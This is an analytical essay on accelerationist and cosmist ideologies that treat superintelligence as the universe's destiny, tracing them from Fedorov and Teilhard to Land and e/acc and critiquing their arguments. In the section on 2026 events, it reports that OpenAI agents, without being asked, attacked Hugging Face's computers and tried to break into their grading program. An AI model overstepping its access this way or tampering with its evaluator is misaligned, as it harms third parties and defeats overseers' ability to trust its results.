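# Ideologies that treat superintelligence as the universe's destiny and its critics as saboteurs

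## What these ideologies claim

Some writers, investors and AI researchers believe that the universe tends towards ever greater intelligence, that people therefore have a duty to build machines far cleverer than themselves, and that those who want to slow the work are enemies of life or of progress. This view is most visible in effective accelerationism, a movement that grew around Silicon Valley in the early 2020s, though parts of the view are much older than computers. People can favour AI, and even want it quickly, without believing any of this.

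### The vocabulary

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. The usual form of this definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A program that outdid every living mathematician but could not run a business would not qualify. Neither would a machine that only matched a capable person across most kinds of work, which people in the field call artificial general intelligence (AGI). One route to superintelligence that AI companies now discuss openly is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of designing their successors, and each generation does that work better than the last.

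*Techno-utopianism* is the belief that technology by itself will bring about an ideal or near-ideal society. The philosopher Bernard Gendron laid out the reasoning in four steps: a technological revolution is under way, technology will continue to grow, that growth will end scarcity, and the end of scarcity will end every major social evil. The last step is the most doubtful. Someone may expect AI to make food, energy and medicine nearly free and still think that restraining cruelty and tyranny will require laws and politics.

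*Accelerationism* is a family of doctrines in favor of speeding up capitalism and technology. The British philosopher Nick Land, its best-known source, argues that capitalism reshapes society by itself and breaks through its own limits if people intensify it. *Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters call for the fastest possible progress in AI, and its founding notes base the case for this on thermodynamics and markets.

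The name plays on *effective altruism* (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Many of its members who work on risks from AI are drawn to *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. They worry above all about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. Longtermism can support either caution or haste. A longtermist who fears extinction will want to go slowly, while one who thinks that each year of delay forfeits future lives may want to hurry.

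Accelerationists dismiss people who warn of AI catastrophe as *doomers* and people who want AI slowed as *decels* (from "decelerationist"). The two labels do not always fit the same person. A general might fear catastrophe but oppose any slowdown because a rival state would get ahead. A trade unionist might want a slowdown to protect jobs without thinking about extinction.

People other than accelerationists also use the word "doomer". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told readers of his essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), to avoid "doomerism". He meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using the word as a slur, or at least as an ad hominem attack on people more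 worried than himself. Eight months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's own warnings draw accusations of "doomerism", so the label is a poor guide to what anyone believes.

### Three claims that people run together

The ideology has three parts, and most confusion about it comes from treating them as one.

The *destiny claim* is that superintelligence is where the universe, evolution or history is heading. Unlike the forecast "if spending goes on like this, we will have superintelligence by 2035", it doesn't depend on a condition that a war, a law or a crash could break. Someone making the destiny claim might say "intelligence has been climbing since the first cell, and no parliament will stop it". (Both quotations are invented, as are the other unattributed examples below.) A pessimist who says "it is coming whatever we do, and I expect it to finish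 us" also holds the destiny claim, while wishing it were false.

Amodei came close to this in his January essay, where he called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". But as thezvi reads him, he means that competing companies and states will go ahead regardless, which is not a cosmic reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. "Inevitable" can therefore mean that powerful AI will arrive, that it will turn out well, or that it will turn out badly, and a person may accept one of these claims and deny the others. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies all three: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that technology follows money and that regulation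 changes where the money goes.

The *duty claim* is that we are morally obliged to hasten superintelligence. A person can think that humanity ought to build it eventually, or with great care, without accepting a duty to build it sooner. The duty claim also doesn't require believing that superintelligence is destined. A doctor might argue that we must hurry because nobody guarantees that we will ever build it, and her patients are dying of things it could cure.

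Company statements often use the language of obligation without going this far. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also asked for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the post also commits the company to forgo superintelligence rather than surrender human control. That commitment is incompatible with an unconditional duty to build it.

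The *sabotage charge* is the claim that critics of AI are wreckers or enemies rather than people with a different judgement. Someone can make it without using the word "sabotage". A politician who says "the senators behind this moratorium are traitors who want China to win" makes the charge with no theory of the cosmos and perhaps no opinion about superintelligence. An accelerationist who says "the universe is waking up, we ought to help it, and my colleagues who want to go slower are making an honest mistake" holds the destiny and duty claims but does not make the sabotage charge.

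The sabotage charge differs from the harsh language common in policy disputes because it accuses critics of hostile intent. "This bill would delay a cure by two years" is an argument about consequences, and it may be right, whereas "The people behind this bill want you to die" is the sabotage charge. Calling someone a doomer mocks the person and skips the argument, but it does not by itself accuse anyone of hostile intent. Neither does an allegation of self-interest. Karpf points out that Amodei proposes to pace an industry in which Anthropic is winning, and that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. He is asking whether an interested party should write the rules, which is a fair question about anybody with money at stake. The same test must apply to what critics say about developers. "Everyone who takes a salary from an AI company is a traitor to the human race" accuses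 developers of hostile intent in the same way.

People who hold all three claims usually present them as a single argument, in which destiny creates the duty and the duty makes obstruction a crime. Both steps are weaker than they look. The sun will eventually burn out, but nobody infers a duty to speed that up. To derive a duty from destiny, one must also claim that the outcome is good. And if no one can prevent superintelligence, its opponents cannot wreck it, so there is little reason to denounce them as saboteurs. A believer can reply that the arrival is certain but the date is not, and that delay does harm in the meantime. That answer is coherent, but it makes the charge depend on how much harm delay does, which has to be estimated.

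### Why the question is live in 2026

Leading AI developers now write about superintelligence as something they expect to build. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls the night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague took in the "sobering fact" that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". Altman and Brockman "look ahead to superintelligence" and ask how far above people it should be allowed to rise, and Amodei writes that AI is overtaking human abilities "in domain after domain". Their companies benefit when people believe their product is about to become the most powerful in history, so these statements are better evidence of what the developers expect, or want others to expect, than of what will happen.

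The biggest change is that the same people are now asking to go slower. Amodei wrote in September that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up AI development. He was also swayed by an attack that a swarm of OpenAI's agents made, without being asked, on the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents tried to break into the program that was grading them. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and said that doing so had a "real competitive cost".

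Pachocki also strongly expects recursive self-improvement. But he warned against treating the prospect as a reason simply to accelerate, according to Sweta Kumari (2026) in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, and wants development to move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. He is building the technology and expects it to improve itself, yet he does not infer a duty to hasten it.

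On 30 November, after an autumn of dispute in Washington over restraints on AI, OpenAI published its post and Amodei published his second essay on pacing. Amodei still called a halt "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. But he proposed legislation that, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Some in Congress consider that far too little. Representative Greg Casar responded the same night that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so.

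The difference between the ideology and an ordinary preference for speed affects how people respond to proposals like these. People who see superintelligence as a product can weigh a waiting period of two or three months against the gain in safety, and reasonable people will disagree about whether the wait is justified. Those who believe superintelligence is the purpose of the universe see nothing to weigh, and they regard anyone who proposes the wait as an opponent of that purpose.

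### What each kind of evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence bear on these ideologies, and each of them answers a question that the others cannot.

Texts (manifestos, essays, posts, speeches) show what a person claimed and with what reservations, which are easy to lose. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote on X when OpenAI published its post in November. Quoting only the words before "but" would lose nearly all of his meaning. Vocabulary can also mislead. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that, in the same week, Altman told a conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. This boast ranks a product against everything else we know of, but it doesn't give the universe a purpose. A text also cannot show how many readers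 agree with it, or whether its author does in private.

Theory and calculation show whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Physicists can check what thermodynamics implies about the growth of intelligence, philosophers can look for the missing premise between a trend and an obligation, and anyone can calculate from a set of assumptions how many deaths a delay would cause or prevent. But a bad argument for destiny may still have a true conclusion, and superintelligence could arrive next year even if it isn't the universe's destiny. These methods also can't show whether a refutation has changed anyone's mind.

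Text analysis can measure how often people say such things. Researchers gather a large body of posts or articles and count words, phrases or ways of framing an opponent, which prevents a writer from building a case on only the most lurid quotations. But counting doesn't capture meaning well. A search for "doomer" and related words would pick up Amodei's warning against doomerism, thezvi's complaint about that warning, and a stranger's insult, and all three would count the same unless somebody read them.

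Case studies follow a single dispute, over a bill, a boardroom or a job, and record who accused whom, in what words, and what happened afterwards. They are the best evidence that an accusation had consequences, but weak evidence that it was typical, because reporters tend to cover bitter disputes. They are also weak evidence that the rhetoric caused the outcome, because money and lobbying usually push in the same direction.

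Surveys can show who believes what, provided that the questions separate the claims. A respondent who agrees that "superintelligence is inevitable" may be an enthusiast or a gloomy forecaster, and a poll with no further questions will group the two together. Results also depend heavily on whether the pollster asks AI researchers, investors or the general public. In experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages and compare their opinions afterwards, which can show that the rhetoric itself changed their views. These experiments usually measure the effect of reading one short text once, on people who may have had no prior opinion.

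## Where the idea of a cosmic destiny for intelligence came from

Long before anyone built an electronic computer, people were predicting that intelligence would fill the universe. Their predictions differed over what drives history and where it ends, and most widely over what would happen to human beings. Some of these writers expected science to bring back everyone who had ever died, and at least one expected nobody to survive.

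### Russian cosmism

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, thought humanity's overriding duty was to use science to resurrect its dead. His followers published his writings after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. He argued that we owe our lives to our parents, as they did to theirs, and that a generation that enjoys progress while its ancestors remain dead is taking advantage of them. The resurrected would need room, so people would have to settle other planets. Fedorov saw nature as a blind force that kills people, and he thought history improves only when people work together to control it. He did not think they were destined to succeed, and he read the Bible's prophecies of the apocalypse as warnings of what would happen if they neglected their duty.

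The idea of a cosmic destiny came from Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher who worked out the basic mathematics of rocket flight and who had studied as a teenager in the library where Fedorov worked. In *The Will of the Universe*, Tsiolkovsky (1928) argued that everything that happens depends on how the universe is arranged, so the universe "or its unknown cause has a will", and we only have to find out what it wants. This does not follow, because everything a clock does also depends on how its parts are arranged, and a clock has no will.

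Tsiolkovsky also believed that all matter can feel, at least faintly. He therefore thought an atom was better off in the brain of a contented, advanced being than in a starving animal, and that over endless time every atom would pass through such brains. In *Theorems of Life*, he wrote that the things that matter most to a conscious being are the continuity of its life, its limitlessness and its bliss. He conceded that life on Earth seems to refute all this, but recommended looking at it "from the height of space."

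In *Cosmic Philosophy*, an article he wrote four months before his death in 1935, Tsiolkovsky expected the most perfect of any intelligent beings in the cosmos to spread everywhere and painlessly end imperfect life, which he thought could only suffer. Humans could join the perfect by improving themselves. In *Citizens of the Universe*, he wanted the world filled "as quickly as possible" and dominated by intellect, which "brings happiness and annihilates sorrow".

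### The Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, gave evolution a destination in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, a few months after his death. He argued that matter tends to become more complex, and that consciousness deepens as it does, from the cell to the nervous system to a creature that can think about itself. Most species spread out and split, but he thought humans had filled the planet and were pressing together instead, so that their minds were beginning to form a single layer of thought around the Earth, which he called the *noosphere*. He reasoned that this convergence must lead to a single point, which he called the *Omega Point* and identified with Christ. He thought people would not dissolve into it, because real union makes each person more distinct, and he allowed that part of humanity might refuse to join.

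In a 1961 review, the biologist Peter Medawar accused Teilhard of taking great pains to deceive himself. Teilhard never measured complexity or consciousness, so it is hard to say what evidence could count against his proposed law connecting them. Bacteria have also flourished for more than three billion years without becoming noticeably more intelligent.

Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, borrowed the name "Omega Point" and tried to support the idea with general relativity. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he assumed that life never dies out and worked out what the universe would have to be like for that to be true. In his scenario, our descendants, by then machines, spread through all of space. When the universe stops expanding and starts to collapse, they steer the collapse so that it goes faster in some directions than in others, and they draw power from the temperature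 differences this creates.

The promise of eternal life comes from a sum. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so a civilisation with power P can process at most

N = ∫ P / (kT ln 2) dt

bits before the final moment. The heat of the collapse makes every bit more expensive. But Tipler calculated that the available power would rise faster than the temperature, fast enough for N to grow without limit even though only a finite time remains. Minds in that universe would never run out of thoughts. They would also be able to simulate everyone who had ever lived, and Tipler expected them to be kind enough to do it, which would give Fedorov his resurrection by computer.

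In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Unless something reverses this, there will be no collapse, and so none of the unlimited computation Tipler expected from it. Tipler has since argued that life will reverse the acceleration, but his argument depends on his starting assumption that life must survive.

### Machines as heirs

Teilhard's layer of thought consisted of people, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to take over the thinking. In *Mind Children* (1988) he borrowed the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began with crystals in clay that copied themselves. According to the theory, carbon molecules first aided this copying, then did more and more of it, and eventually replaced the crystals. Moravec thought that machines were beginning to replace humans in a similar way.

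In this story, competition between ways of passing on information leads to artificial minds that spread through space, while humans either copy their own minds into machines or retire comfortably as their artificial children overtake them. Moravec wrote about this with a parent's affection. But the clay theory, which is itself unproven, shows at most that one replicator can displace another. It gives no reason to think that the next displacement is due, or that those being displaced ought to help.

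Also in 1988, Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in California. They used the word *extropy*, as the opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The Extropians wanted longer lives, better brains, free markets and settlements in space. They imagined limitless expansion with no end point and expected people to choose to become more than human. Max More said extropy was a metaphor, not a force of nature, so the Extropians were less committed to the idea of destiny than their vocabulary suggests.

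Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, added dates to the idea of a cosmic destiny. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divided the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information resides. The first five are atoms, DNA, brains, technology, and a merger of brains with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and saturates matter until the universe "wakes up". He explained this progression by what he called the law of accelerating returns: each stage uses its best product to build the next, so the gaps between stages shrink. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and, around 2045, a *singularity*, a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow. In his version, humans survive by merging with the machines.

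Kurzweil's main evidence for the long trend is a chart of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, with steadily shrinking gaps. But the gaps may shrink because of how people choose milestones, since they remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A monk listing the great events of history in 1200 would probably have found shrinking gaps too. Kurzweil's separate forecast about computers can be tested against what computers do, and dates near 2029 no longer sound eccentric. Even if he is right about 2029, that won't be evidence that the universe will wake up.

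In *The Artilect War* (2005), the Australian-born AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split later this century over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines vastly more intelligent than people. *Cosmists* would feel something like a religious calling to build them, while *Terrans* would want to stop the Cosmists because artilects might exterminate everyone. The war between the two camps would kill billions. De Garis admitted he was torn, but he leaned towards the Cosmists. In his story, though, the Terrans are right about the danger and attack first because they understand it, so he did not treat them as saboteurs.

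### Nick Land and capital as an alien intelligence

Accelerationism developed in the English Midlands while the Extropians in California were planning for very long lives. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* calls it a "British cousin" of Extropianism, equally enthusiastic about free markets and new technology but much more nihilistic. Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there with Sadie Plant in 1995. His 1990s essays, collected in *Fanged Noumena*, mix philosophy, science fiction and pages of deliberately garbled code, and it is often hard to tell which passages are arguments and which are there for effect. He restated the essays' main idea in plainer prose in 2017.

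Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* starts by distinguishing two kinds of feedback. A thermostat keeps a room stable by correcting every departure from a set temperature. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, each sound comes back louder until the system howls. Land thinks capitalism works like the microphone. Trade pays for machines, machines make goods cheaper, cheaper goods widen trade, and the cycle speeds up each time. He calls the way such a process breaks free of whatever held it in place *deterritorialization*, a word he takes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In his account, the process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

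Land then treated the circle as a mind. Markets already process information, since prices reflect what millions of people know and want. Competition rewards whoever processes it better, so money flows towards better calculation, and sooner or later towards machines that calculate without help. Land therefore thought that capital had been turning into AI all along, rather than that researchers would invent AI in a laboratory and then sell it. The *technocapital singularity* is the runaway process in which this machinery improves itself and no longer needs people. In "Meltdown", a talk he gave at Warwick in 1994, Land described man as "a problem, drag" and said that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

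Part of Land's argument is ordinary economics put in frightening terms. Friedrich Hayek had described prices as a way of pooling scattered knowledge half a century earlier. But Hayek's price system serves the people who trade in it, and Land's argument requires it to outgrow them. So far it has not, since sales still need customers, machines need owners and repairers, and contracts need courts. Land can reply that software may one day do all of these jobs. That may be right, but it is a forecast that the history of capitalism does not settle.

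Land claimed that the future can cause events in the present. In 1993 he wrote that what looks like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from its enemy's resources, meaning ours. *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian study of his theory of time, identifies two theses in it, that the future is as real as the past and that it can interfere with the present. Most people would accept the weaker claim that expectations about the future shape the present, as when a firm builds a factory this year because it expects demand next year. The cause in that case is the expectation, which exists now and would have had the same effect if the demand had never arrived.

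"Meltdown" also lists the dates 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before (256 years, then 128, then 64), so the series converges on 2012. Humanity survived that year. By coincidence, a neural network called AlexNet set off the present AI boom that autumn, but it was an image classifier, and Land had predicted a larger change.

Land also has a more conventional argument about what a superintelligence would want. He rejects the *orthogonality thesis*, accepted by many AI safety researchers, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. A brilliant machine could, for example, care only about paperclips. Land argues that more intelligence helps a mind achieve whatever it wants, so minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake will beat minds that treat it as a tool for something else. In the long run, he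 concludes, the winning minds will value only intelligence. When lumpenspace reposted the argument on the forum LessWrong, one commenter answered that the existence of useful intermediate goals does not disprove the thesis, and that we need not value evolution merely because it gave us our values. Both replies are sound. Land may still be right that competition favours minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake, but only if nobody restrains that competition.

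### Ideas that make themselves real

The word *hyperstition*, which combines "hype" and "superstition", came from Land's circle. Avanessian and Hennig's *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?* defines hyperstitions as fictions that cause the conditions which later make them true. Land gave two examples in *Hyperstition*, an interview with Carstens (2009). Cyberspace began as a fiction that attracted investment, and the investment made it real. Believers treat Jerusalem as a holy city with a special place in world history, and their cultural and political investment has given it that place.

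Martel, in a dissertation on hyperstition, calls the theory underdeveloped but fairly straightforward. The sociologist Robert Merton described its core idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The rumour has this effect because banks depend on confidence, whereas no rumour can change the path of an asteroid. Land says only that hyperstition works in favourable circumstances, which he leaves for others to investigate. Superintelligence lies somewhere between the bank and the asteroid. Belief in it attracts investment in chips and data centres, which make it more likely, but belief cannot make a faulty method work.

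Hyperstition is hard to reconcile with destiny, because if an idea comes true only when people believe in it and fund it, they can also stop. But it helps explain why a believer might resent doubt. Unlike doubt about an astronomer's calculation, which has no effect on the asteroid, doubt about a hyperstition takes away some of the belief that would make it true, so a believer can see the sceptic as an obstacle as well as wrong.

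Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* makes a related objection, that the prophecy of extinction relies on history having a goal fixed in advance. Land could answer that a feedback loop can have a direction without a purpose, as a snowball does when it rolls downhill. But according to a New Yorker profile, *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), which Kritik Bakış reprinted, he told admirers in San Francisco that history has a destination and that it is not for humans. Reza Negarestani, a philosopher who has argued with Land's ideas for years, objects most to the step from the destiny claim to the duty claim, which he calls "the promotion of destiny into warrant" in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025).

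### Left accelerationism

Some of Land's readers shared his enthusiasm for technology but rejected the market. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) on the website Critical Legal Thinking. In *Speed Trials*, an interview in Fillip, Williams traced it partly to his dismay at how little the left had to offer after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Srnicek and Williams credit Land with understanding the speed of capitalism better than anyone, but accuse him of confusing speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalism moves fast but only within its own limits, producing patent wars and marginally better gadgets but not the three-hour working day that Keynes forecast in 1930. They want to take over the networks and modelling tools that capitalism has built and use planning to direct them to common ends. One of their models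 is Cybersyn, the Chilean project of the early 1970s to manage an economy by computer, although they admit that it failed.

In their manifesto, Srnicek and Williams treat politics as the force that drives history. They want a society after capitalism, in which people work less and may eventually leave the Earth and overcome the limits of their present bodies. They insist that this is "not techno-utopianism", because technology is never enough without political action. They are therefore accelerationists who reject the idea that intelligence has a cosmic destiny.

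Land dismissed left-wing accelerationists by arguing that anything that keeps speeding society up is capital, so their program could only produce more capitalism. But that definition doesn't settle who will own the machines or who will benefit, which was the whole dispute. Despite the weakness of Land's argument, his side has lasted longer. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, finds that the left-wing movement has faded while right-wing accelerationism persists. Noys, who coined the term "accelerationism" as a criticism, now sees the right-wing form among far-right attackers, who want to speed up social conflict, and in the "upper levels of the corporate world", where effective accelerationism borrows from Land.

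### How far today's movement has left Land behind

Vincent Lê, a philosopher who has written a book about Land, thinks both of these groups get him wrong. In his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), Lê calls Land's thought an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction" and traces it to a lifelong opposition to human self-importance. In Lê's account, Land holds that we all die, that the universe does not revolve around us, and that a machine that surpassed us would make this impossible to ignore. In the late 1980s Land hoped people would learn this from revolution, but by 1993 he had decided they would learn it better from capitalism.

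After a breakdown in 1998, Land left academic life and moved to Shanghai, and in 2012 he published *The Dark Enlightenment*, a long attack on democracy. Lê sees the same motive in Land's earlier and later work. Verso's *On Nick Land* warns against that sort of reading, because a writer's thought can develop in many directions and later positions need not be present in the early work. It would be odd for someone who rejects the idea of destiny in history to treat Land's later politics as inevitable.

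Lê contrasts Land with effective accelerationism through the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". Andreessen also lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*. The two men describe the same machine but disagree about whom it serves. Land also asks less of his readers. Science and Culture quotes Lê's conclusion that all we can contribute to Land's future is "to simply get out of the way". If capital needs no help, nobody has a duty to hasten it, and the call for effort in today's movement has another source.

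The movement is closer to Land's position where it is vague about the future of humans. Noys describes its aim as spreading human consciousness, "or whatever replaces that consciousness", through the universe. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes the movement as less explicit than Land about replacing humanity, but the movement could still agree with him.

Not everyone in Land's audience welcomes human extinction as he does, either. At the San Francisco party described in the New Yorker, young people who worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney sat with him around a fire pit. One person asked what the point of politics was if humanity is doomed, and another asked about having children. The musician Grimes asked whether machines could serve human ends, and said that she felt an urge to make it stop. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the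 universe is more beautiful". The reporter was struck by how unsure these workers seemed of the world they were building. One evening among invited guests is weak evidence about an industry, but it is a reason not to infer people's beliefs from the speakers they go to hear.

### One bundle or several quarrels?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres attribute AI companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to seven movements, whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the modern version promoted by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and rationalism means the online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American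 eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

Several people were involved in more than one of these movements. Bostrom wrote for the Extropians' mailing list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and later wrote some of the texts that longtermists rely on. Yudkowsky went from the Extropian list to singularitarianism and then to rationalism. Goertzel associated with the Extropians, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* and helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". The movements also share ideas, including human enhancement, space settlement and a future containing enormous numbers of happy minds. The link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Huxley also wrote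 the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard. In 2023, Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropian list in the 1990s.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, two left-wing defenders of transhumanism, compared the idea of the bundle to a conspiracy theory in 2023. The comparison is too harsh, because ideas can spread through a mailing list without a secret plan. Their better point is that the bundle joins people who oppose each other. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superintelligence, while effective accelerationists want to race towards it, so the bundle cannot by itself explain why companies race.

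Gebru and Torres can answer that both sides of this dispute agree that superintelligence is possible and that the whole future depends on it. History gives them some support. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared superintelligence, so people with that fear did help start the race to build it.

The eugenic ancestry proves less. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were all eugenicists who built much of modern statistics, but nobody thinks that calculating a correlation makes a person a eugenicist. Nor can the history of these ideas show whether the old prejudices are widespread among people who build AI today. Globaia, which turned the paper's list of affiliations into a data file, fairly cautions that many AI workers do not know how close they are to these movements. Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on ancestry, that developers cannot make a system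 safe when nobody has defined what it is for. Engineers can assess this argument whatever they think of the Extropians, and Jaiswal (2025) puts it near the start of a summary of the paper.

The acronym TESCREAL is a poor guide to who believes that intelligence has a cosmic destiny. It rightly includes Kurzweil, but it also covers Bostrom, Yudkowsky and most effective altruists, who worry about AI because they think the outcome is open. Its seven movements leave out Teilhard and Land, who described history as heading toward a destination.

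### Is it a religion?

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western inventors since the Middle Ages have hoped to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and that AI continues this project by promising a mind without a mortal body. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found four elements in both: a world divided into a higher and a lower part, believers who feel out of place in it, a coming break in history, and new bodies for the saved.

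Some of these writers make the resemblance to religion explicit. Fedorov was a devout Orthodox Christian, Teilhard's Omega is Christ, and Tipler explicitly promised the resurrection of the dead. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church, Way of the Future, for the worship of AI. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, reads accelerationism as a doctrine of the last things that suppresses its own religious content. On his visit to San Francisco, Land hailed the AI boom as "holy, holy, holy capitalism".

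Other features of religion are mostly missing. Believers in the singularity do not generally pray, meet for worship or accept a scripture as binding. Critics who in 2026 call the believers a cult are making a stronger charge, because a cult usually has a leader who controls the members and makes it hard to leave. Some small group may fit that description, and critics who think so should give evidence about that group. Strangers who put the same abbreviation after their names online do not fit it. People also compare fears of AI to religion, as Amodei did when he called some of them "quasi-religious". A forecast that AI will soon kill everyone also predicts an end of the world, and it equally deserves to be judged on the evidence.

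A forecast that perfectly matched a religious belief could still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in an extremely dense state, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle suspected that people liked the theory because it resembled Genesis. Hoyle may have been right about why they liked it, but the theory was correct. Similarly, Tsiolkovsky believed that atoms can feel, but his equation for the speed that a rocket gains from its fuel doesn't depend on that belief.

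The resemblance is still a reason to check where people are relying on hope or dread instead of evidence. One way is to ask believers in advance what would change their minds. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 will be wrong if that year passes without it. His sixth epoch can't be tested this way, because no disappointment in our lifetimes could show that the universe will never "wake up".

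## What the founding texts of effective accelerationism say

Nick Land thought capital did not need anyone's help. Effective accelerationists kept his view of the market as a kind of mind but turned it into a cause people could join. Their fullest early statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which two pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, published in July 2022. In 2023 Marc Andreessen reached a much larger audience with two essays. He recommends Beff Jezos and bayeslord to his readers, but argues for speed on different grounds and hopes for a different future.

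### Who wrote the notes

Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist whose name Forbes revealed in December 2023. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the podcaster Lex Fridman said that Verdon had a doctorate in quantum machine learning and had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon then founded Extropic, which designs physics-based hardware to run generative AI. Its name resembles the Extropians' word for order and vitality, and through the company he has a financial interest in the growth he recommends. He was not the movement's only founder. The notes refer to an earlier "original post" by a third user, Swarthy.

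Verdon told Steve Hsu, a physicist who interviewed him in mid-2026, that every AI lab was a "doomer lab" when he came to the Bay Area, and that he wanted to provide a counterweight. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, describes the opponents more harshly, as movements that "sow distrust of technology" and seek to undermine AI, which is close to accusing them of sabotage. In the notes, Verdon and bayeslord make a milder complaint, calling their opponents "alarmists" and accusing them of misunderstanding how the world works.

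### The argument step by step

The notes consist of nearly forty short points, which the authors say they put together quickly. This report rearranges them slightly into nine steps and adds words in brackets to show what kind of claim each step is.

1. Matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of that energy. The authors take this from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it *dissipative adaptation*. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy. (Physics.)
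2. Life copies itself because more copies use up more free energy, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency. (Physics, applied to biology.)
3. Intelligence is a faster form of adaptation. Evolution takes generations to fit a creature to its surroundings, whereas a creature that recognises patterns can find food this afternoon. With enough scale, intelligence becomes conscious. (Biology, then speculation.)
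4. Large groups of agents, such as companies and states, form "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Under capitalism, resources tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation. (Economics.)
5. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, a view the authors credit to Land. (Economics, by analogy.)
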